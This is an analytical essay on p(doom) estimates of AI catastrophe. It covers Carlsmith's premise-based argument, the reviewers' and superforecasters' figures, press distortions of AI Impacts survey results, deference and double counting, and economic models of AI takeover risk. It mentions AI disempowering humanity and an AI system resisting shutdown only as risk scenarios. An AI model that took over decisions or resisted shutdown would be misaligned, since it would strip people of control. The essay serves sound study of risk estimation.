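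Critics of the method say that dividing an argument into many premises makes the answer too low, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and each extra premise lowers the product. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 estimated Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at 2 percent by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver probably overlooked how closely the stages were related, since a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the rest.

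The estimate can also depend on which outcome is broken into steps. Someone who thinks catastrophe requires six steps, each 90 percent likely, will put the risk at 53 percent. Someone who thinks survival requires six steps, each 90 percent likely, will put it at 47 percent. The two estimates are close even though the first person expects every step to go badly and the second expects every step to go well. Eli Lifland, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes an objection of this kind in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He thinks the premises focus on avoiding catastrophe when they should focus on how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this may bias Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers towards low estimates.

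In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith answered that when a claim isn't broken into premises, it can be hard to see how many things have to happen for it to come true. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to about 5 percent, as the original six did. But he had deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions and was used to thinking in terms of the original six, so the agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

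Carlsmith took his definition of existential catastrophe from Ord's book, and for the first premise he relied partly on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's forecasts of AI progress. Christiano, Evan Hubinger and Katja Grace of AI Impacts commented on his work. He warns that the people he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned" and says he tried to allow for this in his probabilities. His 5 percent is therefore closer to an all-things-considered estimate than to an independent impression.

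### What the reviewers gave

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report, and twelve let it publish their reviews and probabilities. Although they had all read the same argument, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2070 differed widely.

| Reviewer | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | Under 0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% |
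| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% |
| Nate Soares | Over 77% |

The median estimate is just under 3 percent, while the mean is about 17 percent, which happens to match Ord's one in six. Soares's estimate is almost four million times as high as Thorstad's. Thorstad, a philosopher, assigned a probability of 0.1 percent to the premise that safe systems are much harder to build and 0.5 percent to the premise that AI would go on to disempower humanity. He wanted a more positive argument for the claim that AI systems with all sorts of goals would seek power. Soares expected civilization to respond so incompetently that it could fail to solve even a fairly easy safety problem.

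The reviewers' overall estimates show little sign of anchoring on Carlsmith's 5 percent, but some of their probabilities for individual premises may come from his. Four reviewers gave exactly his 80 percent for incentives, and two gave exactly his 65 percent for whether the systems would be possible by 2070. Aschenbrenner matched him on three premises in a row, with 80, 40 and 65 percent. The matches may reflect anchoring, or the reviewers may have deliberately kept his numbers where they had no objection. Deference would be reasonable on the 2070 premise, because Carlsmith didn't argue for his 65 percent in the report and the reviewers had little to dispute. Some of the matches could also be chance, because 80 percent is a common round number.

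Kokotajlo gave an overall estimate of 65 percent, although his probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44 percent. He was one of the reviewers who worried that long chains of premises produce low estimates.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. They gave a median of 1 percent for the whole argument. On the first three premises they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith, with medians of 80, 90 and 58 percent, which multiply to 42 percent against his 21. On the last three they gave 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to only 0.5 percent against his 25. So the superforecasters thought it more likely than he did that companies would have dangerous systems within reach, but far less likely that the outcome would be catastrophic. (Their six medians multiply to 0.2 percent,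 not 1, because the median for each premise can come from a different person.)

Carlsmith moved his estimate only somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust them on such distant questions. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people rating the risk lower than he does, so adjusting further for the same disagreement would count it twice.

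### Whether a rough number is better than none

Carlsmith defends his numbers as a way of communicating. A phrase such as "significant risk" could mean 1 percent to one reader and 40 percent to another, and they might never discover that they disagree. Because Carlsmith gave a probability for each premise, Thorstad could show exactly where he thought the argument failed. The defence works well for the six premises but much less well for the 5 percent alone, because readers who see only that figure can't tell where to object.

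titotal considers a broader defence. Most people don't know the population of Tanzania, but they know that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, so even a bad guess contains some information. titotal replies that guesses about extinction have no such sensible limits and can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The blogger also describes a mistake that feels like modesty. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may think it overconfident to give Yellowstone less than a 5 percent chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, when the scientific estimate is about 0.007 percent. The same instinct could inflate an estimate for risks that nobody has thought of yet.

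Estimates extrapolated from real data can still be very uncertain. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. titotal extended that pattern to the whole human population and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the recorded attacks killed far fewer people than extinction would, and a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times lower.

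Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, reviewed the methods behind such estimates before Ord's book appeared. They accept that a number gives people something to use and improve, but warn that an erroneous or overconfident one can be worse than no assessment. How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on its purpose. A government choosing which danger to work on first may need to know only which is more likely, while an insurer needs the probability itself. Ord's estimates are better suited to the first purpose, since he offers them as orders of magnitude. An author who makes a rough estimate to draw attention to a problem can't stop others from using it in a cost-benefit calculation.

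One alternative is to give a range. In *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, which urges policymakers to look beyond single probabilities, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. If each hidden side could have a star or be blank, the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. A single number would hide the fact that half the die is unknown.

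Rowe and Beard observe that policymakers and journalists often turn a range into a single prediction by taking its middle or one of its ends. Others take a wide range as a sign that the experts know too little to be worth listening to. Rowe and Beard's example is an estimate that the yearly chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 percent. They argue that an upper limit as high as 7 percent is itself a reason to pay more attention, even though a reader could dismiss so wide a range as useless.

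## What changes when a figure is repeated

Most people meet a p(doom) figure in an essay, a talk or a news story, and everyone who passes it on has a reason to shorten it. They usually keep the number but more easily drop the words explaining whose estimate it is, what event it covers and what it assumes.

### Half of AI researchers

In 2023, talks and opinion pieces spread the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The claim came from one version of the extinction question in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. That version asked about human inability to control AI causing extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts contacted 4,271 researchers, of whom 738 took part and 162 answered this version. Half of those 162 gave 10 percent or more.

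Sundin writes in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, made this result the main argument of a popular talk. Sundin also quotes the version on Harris's website. The physicist Max Tegmark brought the claim to a wider audience in April 2023 with *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, an essay for Time.

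| Version | Whose estimate of 10% or more | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 survey | Half of the 162 people who answered | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, because humans cannot control AI |
| Harris's website | "Half of AI researchers" | Humans "go extinct from their inability to control AI" |
| Tegmark in Time | "half of AI researchers" | AI "causing human extinction" |

Harris attributed the answers of 162 respondents to AI researchers in general and left out disempowerment. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, so his sentence is closer to the broad version of the question, which asked about AI advances in general. The median answer to that version was 5 percent, so fewer than half of the 149 people who answered it gave 10 percent or more. Tegmark could correctly reply that anyone who sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe through loss of control should see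 at least as much from AI as a whole, but the researchers who got the broad version did not answer that way.

The claim kept changing. Later in the same essay, Tegmark wrote "half of all AI researchers". Futurism quoted his first version. In an online bibliography, the abstract of Tegmark's essay reports that half of AI researchers "acknowledge" the probability, as if it were a fact. Sundin adds that the historian Yuval Noah Harari, writing in the New York Times, credited the estimate to "over 700 top academics". Roughly that many people took the survey, but fewer than a quarter of that number answered the question.

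### The four percent rebuttal

Sundin's main objection to the claim is that the question had a response rate of about 4 percent (162 of 4,271). He also calculates that only 22 percent of survey takers answered it, which he calls low too. In both calculations, he counts people who never saw the question as if they had refused to answer it.

AI Impacts showed most questions, including this one, to only a random fraction of respondents. In 2023, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90 percent answered the most skipped one. AI Impacts says its other waves were very similar. The response rate to worry about in 2022 is therefore the survey's overall 17 percent. AI Impacts notes that a more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, did have a 4 percent response rate.

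Asking a random fraction of respondents makes a result less precise without biasing it. If half of 162 randomly chosen people give a probability of at least 10 percent, the share among all 738 probably lies between 43 and 57 percent. AI Impacts put the same question to a group four times as large in 2023 and got nearly the same result, with 51 percent giving at least 10 percent.

Sundin has better objections. The respondents to the 2022 survey had all published at one of two conferences, so they did not represent everyone who works on AI. The people who spread the claim also picked the higher median from two similar questions.

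### Medians in the news

The 2023 survey got wide coverage when its results came out in January 2024. Scientific American criticized the survey but described its median correctly, writing that half of respondents "predicted a probability of 5 percent or more".

IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) described the median as "an average estimate of 5%". Most readers will take that to be a mean, but the survey's means were higher than its medians. For the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the median was 5 percent and the mean was 9 percent.

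Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presents the median as if all the researchers agreed on it. Its first sentence puts a 5 percent chance on AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity, but the median for catastrophe through loss of control was 10 percent. Gizmodo combined the number from one version of the question with the cause from another, which made researchers sound less worried. Tegmark also mixed the two versions, with the opposite effect.

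The New York Post's *Could AI cause human extinction* reported that 58 percent of the scientists believed "there is a 5% chance" of extinction or another catastrophe. Those 58 percent actually put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5 percent *or more*, and most of that group put it at 10 percent or more. Only about 20 percent of all respondents gave an answer of at least 5 but less than 10 percent.

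BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* attributes a flat 5 percent to "over 1,500" researchers. The 1,500 probably comes from the same result, because 58 percent of the 2,704 people who answered the question is 1,568. A careless reader could then conclude that 5 percent of researchers are worried about extinction, which would mistake a probability for a share of people and make the typical respondent's view look like that of a small minority.

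### From catastrophe to extinction

Tegmark, Gizmodo and BroBible left out disempowerment and reported the survey's answers as estimates of extinction. AI Impacts suspects that "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind. It also says, on anecdotal evidence, that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about other problems than about extinction.

An estimate can also look like an estimate of extinction when it is reported alongside one. In its coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, Axios reported Evan Hubinger's view that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, then wrote that influential figures had "echoed" his position for years. It gave three examples. Geoffrey Hinton had given a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction, Elon Musk had put "the risk" as high as 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, Hubinger's chief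 executive, had given a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly".

Axios quoted Amodei accurately, but his words could describe a disaster that most people survive, so we can't infer from his 25 percent how likely he thinks it is that everyone dies. Someone skimming the story would probably conclude that four prominent people had estimated the same thing. Axios explains that "doom" is a catch-all and lists different routes to catastrophe, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons or a system that resists shutdown, but it doesn't say how many people would die.

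Many people may have formed their first impression of p(doom) from this episode. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman says in *Will AI kill us all* (2026) that Coxon's thread had more than 170 million views within days. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or a marketing ploy, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Sometimes an editor has to specify which event a probability refers to. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Hinton as saying that "the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent". The editors added the words in brackets. Those words may well be a fair reading of what he meant, but anyone who keeps them and drops the brackets will attribute the editors' description of the event to Hinton.

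### Missing deadlines and conditions

Hubinger's estimate covers the risk up to a set date, but the three figures Axios placed beside it have no end date, so readers can't tell whether those figures imply a higher or lower yearly risk than his.

Repeating a figure can also drop the conditions attached to it. The New York Post's 58 percent comes from respondents who were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The newspaper left out that assumption and reported their answers as the overall chance of catastrophe from AI.

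Klainerman handles deadlines and conditions more carefully than most, in a note on other researchers who gave estimates around the time of Coxon's resignation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and Klainerman notes that the statement cited gives no time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI "reportedly" gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The condition matters because his overall estimate could be much lower. It would be 45 percent, for example, if he saw an even chance of regulation or a slowdown and thought either would reduce the risk to 20 percent.

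Klainerman takes Williams's 70 percent figure from BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site. His "reportedly" marks the figure as secondhand, but a later author could cite Klainerman's paper and drop the word. A number from a news site would then appear to have a scholarly source, though nobody had checked what Williams said. Klainerman himself thinks predictions that AI will soon kill everyone are irresponsible, so critics of these estimates help circulate them too.

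### How an assumption became an estimate

The best documented case of a figure changing as people repeated it comes from climate economics rather than AI. It began with the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the subject. Economists commonly give less weight to benefits in the distant future, partly because humanity might be extinct by then. The Stern Review's model assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year. On that assumption, a benefit 100 years away counts for about 90 percent as much as the same benefit today (0.999¹⁰⁰).

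A 2016 report on global catastrophic risks by the Global Priorities Project, a research group at Oxford, and the Global Challenges Foundation said in its main text that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, traces the report's use of this figure in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). He finds the word "suggested" technically accurate but misleading. A full-page quotation in the report repeated the sentence about the Stern Review and added that, "If this estimate is correct", a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

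Robinson Meyer wrote about the comparison in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (The Atlantic, 2016). In the original version, he wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the 0.1 percent and that the Global Challenges Foundation "estimates" a 9.5 percent chance of extinction within a century. The second number follows from the first, because a yearly risk of 0.1 percent compounds to 9.5 percent over 100 years (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The arithmetic is correct, but the 9.5 percent is no better supported than the assumed 0.1 percent, although its decimal place makes it look like a research finding.

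Other outlets made further changes:

- The condition disappeared. Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes*, told readers of Fortune that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car accident, with no "if".
- The cause became narrower. Meyer had mentioned climate change and accidental nuclear war in the sentence before the 0.1 percent. On the technology site Slashdot, HughPickens.com, in *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, merged the two sentences, so that 0.1 percent became the yearly risk of extinction from those two causes alone. He also credited the estimate to the foundation instead of the Stern Review.
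- The event became milder. The report was about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity, while the 0.1 percent was for the death of everyone. Harthorne (2016), in *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*, ran the two together and defined a "human extinction event" as one that kills 10 percent or more.

A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that the Stern Review had never offered the 0.1 percent as a scientific estimate. The Global Priorities Project accepted the criticism, published a correction that linked to it, and got The Atlantic to amend its article. Sandman thinks the group did as much as anyone could reasonably expect. But The Atlantic's correction introduced a new mistake by giving the yearly chance of extinction as .01, or 1 percent, which is ten times the Stern Review's figure. A yearly risk of 1 percent would compound to 63 percent over a century.

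The figure kept spreading after the correction. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, reported that the authors had had to add "nuance and context", but still gave the chance of extinction in the next century as 9.5 percent. Although he mentioned that the yearly risk might be as high as 0.2 percent, which would make the total about 18 percent, he compounded only the lower figure, turning a range for the yearly risk into a single number for the century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a later essay that criticizes the philosopher David Thorstad, again says that the Stern Review "estimated" the probability.

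Sandman recalls a similar case from 2004. An economist at the US Centers for Disease Control used a computer model to estimate the toll of a flu pandemic, assuming it would be fairly mild, and got 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many news outlets reported that the agency had "predicted" that many deaths from bird flu. People who build a model have to put some number into it and know how little support that number has, but a journalist who sees only the result can't easily tell.

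### Which figures get quoted

Even if everyone copied figures perfectly, those in circulation could misrepresent what experts believe, because striking figures are more likely to be quoted. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers who all answer honestly, 60 put the risk at 1 percent, 30 at 10 percent and 10 at 50 percent. Journalists quote three of the first group, six of the second and eight of the third.

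| | All 100 researchers | The 17 journalists quote |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | About 9% | About 27% |

In this example, the average quoted estimate is three times the average of all estimates, even though no researcher exaggerated and no journalist misquoted anyone. The actual pattern is probably less one-sided, because a famous scientist who dismisses the risk also gets press coverage. Low but unremarkable estimates are the most likely to go unreported. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1 percent or less, but none of the most quoted figures is that low.

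Selecting high estimates also tends to select mistakes. Suppose the right answer were 10 percent, and ten experts each missed it by a random amount, typically 5 percentage points in either direction. Their average would be close to 10 percent, but the highest estimate would usually be around 18 percent. An expert whose estimate stands out may have noticed something the others overlooked, or she may have made the largest error.

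Selection also happens within a single survey. Sundin shows how an optimist could have reported the 2022 results. Of the 559 people who divided 100 percent among five possible outcomes of very advanced AI, 110 gave at least an even chance to an "extremely good" outcome, and only 50 gave as much to an "extremely bad" one. The mean was 24 percent for "extremely good" and 14 percent for "extremely bad". He jokes that the headline could have been a 50 percent chance of paradise. That would also have misled readers, since only a fifth of respondents gave the "extremely good" outcome at least an even chance.

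Public lists of p(doom) figures are selective in both the people they include and the statements they quote. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* accompanies a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone, and it collects comments from prominent scientists "on catastrophic AI outcomes". People who find the idea far-fetched have less reason to comment. The list gives Hinton's personal view of more than 50 percent, while Axios gives the 10 to 20 percent he reaches after allowing for other people's opinions. Both figures are his, so a compiler can make him sound several times more or less worried without misquoting him.

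Lists can also go out of date. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent in his report, and a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. A list compiled from the original report would still show 5 percent.

### The case for a short number

People who quote these figures can argue that a short number, even a crude one, gets attention for a danger that would otherwise be neglected. Sandman offers some psychological support for this, arguing that when a risk is both terrible and unlikely, people tend to fix on one of these facts and ignore the other, and that they treat the least likely disasters as impossible. A figure such as 10 percent makes it harder to dismiss extinction in this way. The reaction to Hubinger's estimate also suggests that numbers attract attention. Axios describes growing alarm in Washington, where Senator Bernie Sanders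 was preparing to brief colleagues on the dangers of AI. But Hubinger was also backing a colleague's public resignation from a company building AI, so we can't tell how much of the attention was due to the number.

Sandman doubts that better numbers would persuade many people. He thinks that even if the car-crash comparison had used an indisputable calculation, many readers would have explained it away, reasoning that a catastrophe larger than any they had heard of must be extremely unlikely.

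AI Impacts makes a more modest case for publishing its results. It says the survey disproved a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Katja Grace, who led the survey, told New Scientist that most AI researchers "don't find it strongly implausible that advanced AI destroys humanity", and the New York Post repeated the remark. AI Impacts adds that governments already rely on guesses about the future when they decide whether to regulate a technology or rush it. It would rather they used the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. But it also recommends treating the figures as rough and responding with further study rather than acting on the exact numbers.

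This defence works when the point doesn't depend on the exact figure. Many researchers take extinction seriously whether the median is 5 percent or 10, so Tegmark's readers still learned something true, even though his sentence was inaccurate. The car-crash comparison does depend on the figure. About 1 American in 9,395 dies in a crash each year, so if the yearly risk of extinction were 0.005 percent instead of 0.1, a crash would be about twice as likely as extinction to kill a typical person.

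A short claim can still be accurate. "Half of the researchers who answered put the risk of AI causing extinction or something similar at 5 percent or more" is only seven words longer than Tegmark's version.

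## How published figures enter later estimates

People seldom explain how much of their p(doom) comes from other people's figures. Geoffrey Hinton is an exception, because he has given both his own estimate and one adjusted for what others think.

### Hinton's private and public figures

In 2023 Hinton would not give a number for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. When asked, he laughed and said it was between "naught percent and 100 percent", then added only that it was "not inconceivable", according to the transcript in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*.

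In a 2024 question session at METR, which measures what AI models can do, he said he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent. He said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know" would be 10 to 20 percent.

The lower figure is the one that spread. ZME Science reports that Hinton gave it on BBC Radio 4 at the end of the year. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) described it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. Although the headline has him shortening the odds, he had given the same range at METR months earlier. In a 2025 CBS interview quoted by TechSpot, he said he was in the "unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk" that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI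 systems taking over. He called this "just a wild guess".

Hinton's range stayed the same while the event changed from extinction within 30 years to a takeover with no deadline. The second event is broader and has longer to happen, so one would expect a higher number. He may think the two events are almost equally likely, or he may have settled on a range and kept using it.

Hinton's remark about Musk doesn't show that he copied Musk's figure. Hinton had already given the range of 10 to 20 percent in 2024 and said it came from the opinions of people he knew, but he didn't say whether Musk was one of them. Anyone who counts the two men as separate sources for that range therefore can't tell whether Musk's opinion is already part of Hinton's figure.

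It is also unclear which number Hinton believes. If 50 percent is his independent impression and 10 to 20 percent is his all-things-considered estimate, then learning what others think did lower his estimate. But he said that he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50 percent and that he doesn't say so, which could mean that he still believes the higher number and offers the lower one as a fair summary of opinion. The higher number is the better guide to what Hinton himself concluded from decades of work on neural networks.

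A figure based on other people's opinions also depends on remembering those opinions correctly. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* notes that earlier in the same session Hinton said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to humanity, was 99.999 percent confident of disaster. The page, which accompanies a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, denies that he is that confident and calls such certainty "insane".

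### Counting the same people twice

Suppose a scientist's independent impression is 50 percent and her peers all say 5 percent. She combines the two estimates by averaging their log-odds, a common way of pooling probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1 and 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. The natural logarithms are 0 and −2.94.

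The scientist gives her peers 60 percent of the weight, because there are more of them. Her combined log-odds are 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−2.94), or −1.77, which converts back to about 15 percent. She publishes that figure without explaining where it came from.

A reader who wants to give the scientist and her peers equal weight averages her log-odds of −1.77 with their −2.94, gets −2.36, and concludes that the risk is about 9 percent.

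| What the reader averages equally | Weight of the scientist's own view | Weight of the peers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her independent impression (50%) and the peers' 5% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
| Her published figure (15%) and the peers' 5% | 20% | 80% | 9% |

The reader has counted the peers twice. They make up half of his average directly and 60 percent of the scientist's half, for a total weight of 80 percent. If a second reader averaged the first reader's 9 percent with the same 5 percent, he would get about 7 percent, and the scientist's own view would make up only a tenth of the result.

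Double counting pulls an estimate towards whichever opinion gets counted twice. In this example it more than halves the estimated risk, although people often worry that famous figures push estimates up. It may also lower estimates in Hinton's case. If the people he knows typically say 5 percent, then he gave their views roughly half to three quarters of the weight when he moved from 50 percent to between 10 and 20 percent. Anyone who later averages his public figure with lower ones will count those views again.

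Publishing the independent impression avoids the problem because readers can then choose the weights themselves. Publishing both numbers, as Hinton did at METR, also works if people repeat both. But someone who has heard 10 percent many times can't be sure that it had no effect on her independent impression, even if she leaves it out of her calculation.

### When to defer

Double counting is a reason to be careful about what one publishes, but one should still consider what other people think. If a scientist learns that equally well-informed colleagues put the risk at a tenth of her estimate, either she or they have probably overlooked something, and she can't assume the mistake is theirs. For decisions such as whether to change career or how a government should spend money, she should use her best estimate based on all the evidence, including other people's judgments.

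Most people have no time to study the arguments about extinction. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is reasonable for them to adopt a rough consensus of people they trust. But it calls deferring to mainstream AI experts "pretty silly", because so many of them pay little attention to those arguments.

An estimate can differ considerably depending on whom one trusts. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median almost twice as high as those who had thought little about it. The first group's greater knowledge is a reason to trust it more, but the group is also partly selected for finding the arguments convincing, because people who don't have less reason to keep thinking about them.

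Deference also has a downside for everyone else. A person who adopts the consensus can't say which argument supports her estimate or what would change it. If enough people do this, a mistake in the original reasoning can go uncorrected for a long time.

There is little direct evidence on how common deference is. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity", which presented humanity as almost certain to die soon, was influential because readers habitually give weight to whatever he thinks. The critic observes that the post contained few substantial arguments and doubts that it would have had nearly as much influence under another name. That is plausible, but it is one reader's impression of a community. A despairing post by a founder of the field could also have attracted attention from people whose own estimates didn't change.

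An economist told Shapira, who hosts the interview show Doom Debates, that his p(doom) used to be low because he found the arguments that a superintelligent machine would decide to kill everyone "patently wrong". He had also noticed that most forecasters considered this very unlikely. While thinking about AI agents and reading other people's forecasts, he came to suspect that he had been focusing on the wrong danger, and his estimate rose. The forecasts apparently gave him something new to think about, not just a number to copy. A published estimate that comes with a scenario can improve a reader's independent impression.

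Jan Leike's estimate is harder to interpret because his interviewer supplied the numbers. Leike, who co-leads alignment research at Anthropic, appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* with a range of 10 to 90 percent. The interviewer had said his own guess was somewhere in that range, and Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too." Leike may well have already held that view, but a range this wide is easy to accept, and he might have agreed to 5 to 80 percent if the interviewer had suggested that instead. A list that quotes his answer as an expert estimate is therefore recording his agreement with the interviewer's range.

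### Saying a number for its effect

Everyone in the examples so far has reported a sincere estimate, but a LessWrong user called thebigmuscle points out that people who want to change someone's mind have a reason to misstate theirs. If you believe the risk is 10 percent and your friend believes it is 1 percent, telling her 20 may bring her closer to your true estimate than telling her 10 would.

The incentive to exaggerate can be large. If the friend starts at 1 percent and averages the two estimates in log-odds with equal weight, reporting your actual estimate of 10 percent moves her to about 3 percent, while claiming 20 percent moves her to about 5. You would have to claim 55 percent to bring her to 10.

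One commenter objected that the friend has the same incentive. If she says 0.1 percent instead of 1, and you also give both views equal weight, you will end up at 1 percent instead of 3. Two people can exaggerate in opposite directions and both end up misinformed. The same commenter added that the pressure at their workplace was to give a lower number than they believed, and another said that people judged them for having a high p(doom). thebigmuscle answered that such pressures vary, but that people who see a danger will always feel a moral reason to overstate it.

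These are conjectures about motives, and nobody in the discussion measured how often people misreport. Exaggeration is hard to detect because nobody can check a p(doom) against an outcome. If listeners suspect it, they will also discount honest estimates, which gives honest speakers a reason to exaggerate too. Adjusting a number for an audience can also lower it, as Hinton's public figure shows.

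*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* raises the possibility that p(doom) estimates affect the risk itself. A speaker may give a high figure to mean only that nothing will be done to prevent a catastrophe. If listeners take it to mean that nothing can be done, they may give up on prevention, and the estimate could help bring about the disaster it predicts.

### Numbers as marks of identity

Yudkowsky has asked people to stop exchanging p(doom) figures, even though some assume that he started the practice. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his complaint that the figures serve as a marker of personal identity. He had earlier objected to people swapping predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, and he thinks p(doom) meets the same psychological need. He also doubts that forcing rough intuitions into numbers helps people.

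If a number signals which group someone belongs to, people have a reason to choose it apart from the evidence. Members of a group may then give similar figures because they want to belong, even if none of them defers to the others' judgment. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly says that some people use the term p(doom) itself to show that they are insiders, and that they may not all understand that such a figure expresses a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. The audience is even less likely to know this. When the chief strategist of a large investment research firm told CNBC that the odds of AI destroying humanity by mid-century were 50/50, the average viewer presumably took this as a finding about the world.

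Conversations on Doom Debates illustrate how people use their estimates to place themselves relative to others. In an interview with a guest named Justin, Shapira called himself "a moderate" at 50 percent and joked that Justin was "out-dooming" him on his own show. Shapira also recalled Justin's estimate for 2040 as 10 percent, while Justin thought he had said 5 and described it as "just my gut trying to be distilled into a number". A regular viewer might come to regard 50 percent as a middling estimate, although it would be extreme among AI researchers generally.

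*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the number is useful for sorting people. If someone at a leading AI company gives less than 1 percent, the post's author assumes that they probably don't know the arguments and may try to explain them. If they give 80 percent, the conversation can move on to what they should do about it. This is an efficient way to start a discussion, but it also shows why someone who knows the arguments and rejects them might hesitate to give a low number, since they would first have to prove that they aren't ignorant.

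Other defenders say that p(doom) needs to convey only about one bit of information, namely whether someone thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the analyst Dean Ball debated AI policy, one gave more than 90 percent and the other less than 0.1, which explained much of their disagreement. For that purpose, the difference between 10 and 20 percent hardly matters, and neither does modest anchoring. Both matter more when someone uses the exact number in an average or other calculation.

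Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" they think would prevent extinction than for their p(doom). Critics reply that the question is vague about which government would carry out the policy and how small the remaining risk would have to be. Still, an answer has to include some account of where the danger comes from. People can't provide that by repeating a percentage, although they could repeat a slogan.

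Another option is to exchange reasons for changing one's mind. A lifelong pessimist might lower his p(doom) from 99 percent to 90 percent after reading about a new safety technique. His odds of doom have then fallen by a factor of 11, from 99:1 to 9:1, so he sees the technique as strong evidence for hope. Someone who hears only the 90 percent may become more worried, even though the pessimist's evidence should make them less worried.

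### Economic models that use p(doom)

Economists have started to use p(doom) figures when they calculate whether the benefits of advanced AI would justify its dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) takes its figures from a public list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. The paper lists Hinton at 50 percent, his private figure, while newspapers still quote his public one.

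They divide p(doom) into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is the chance that AI capable of doing all economically valuable work arrives. The second, p₂, is the chance that it then takes over important decisions from humans. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and the fourth, p₄, is the chance that its goals are good at first but later go wrong and can't be corrected. Doom follows from either of the last two, so

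p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner chose these four numbers themselves to roughly reproduce the total for each person on PauseAI's list. Nobody on the list had supplied the numbers, and Growiec and Prettner warn readers not to attribute them to the people named.

| Person or group | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Resulting p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 70% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 48% |
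| Elon Musk | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% |
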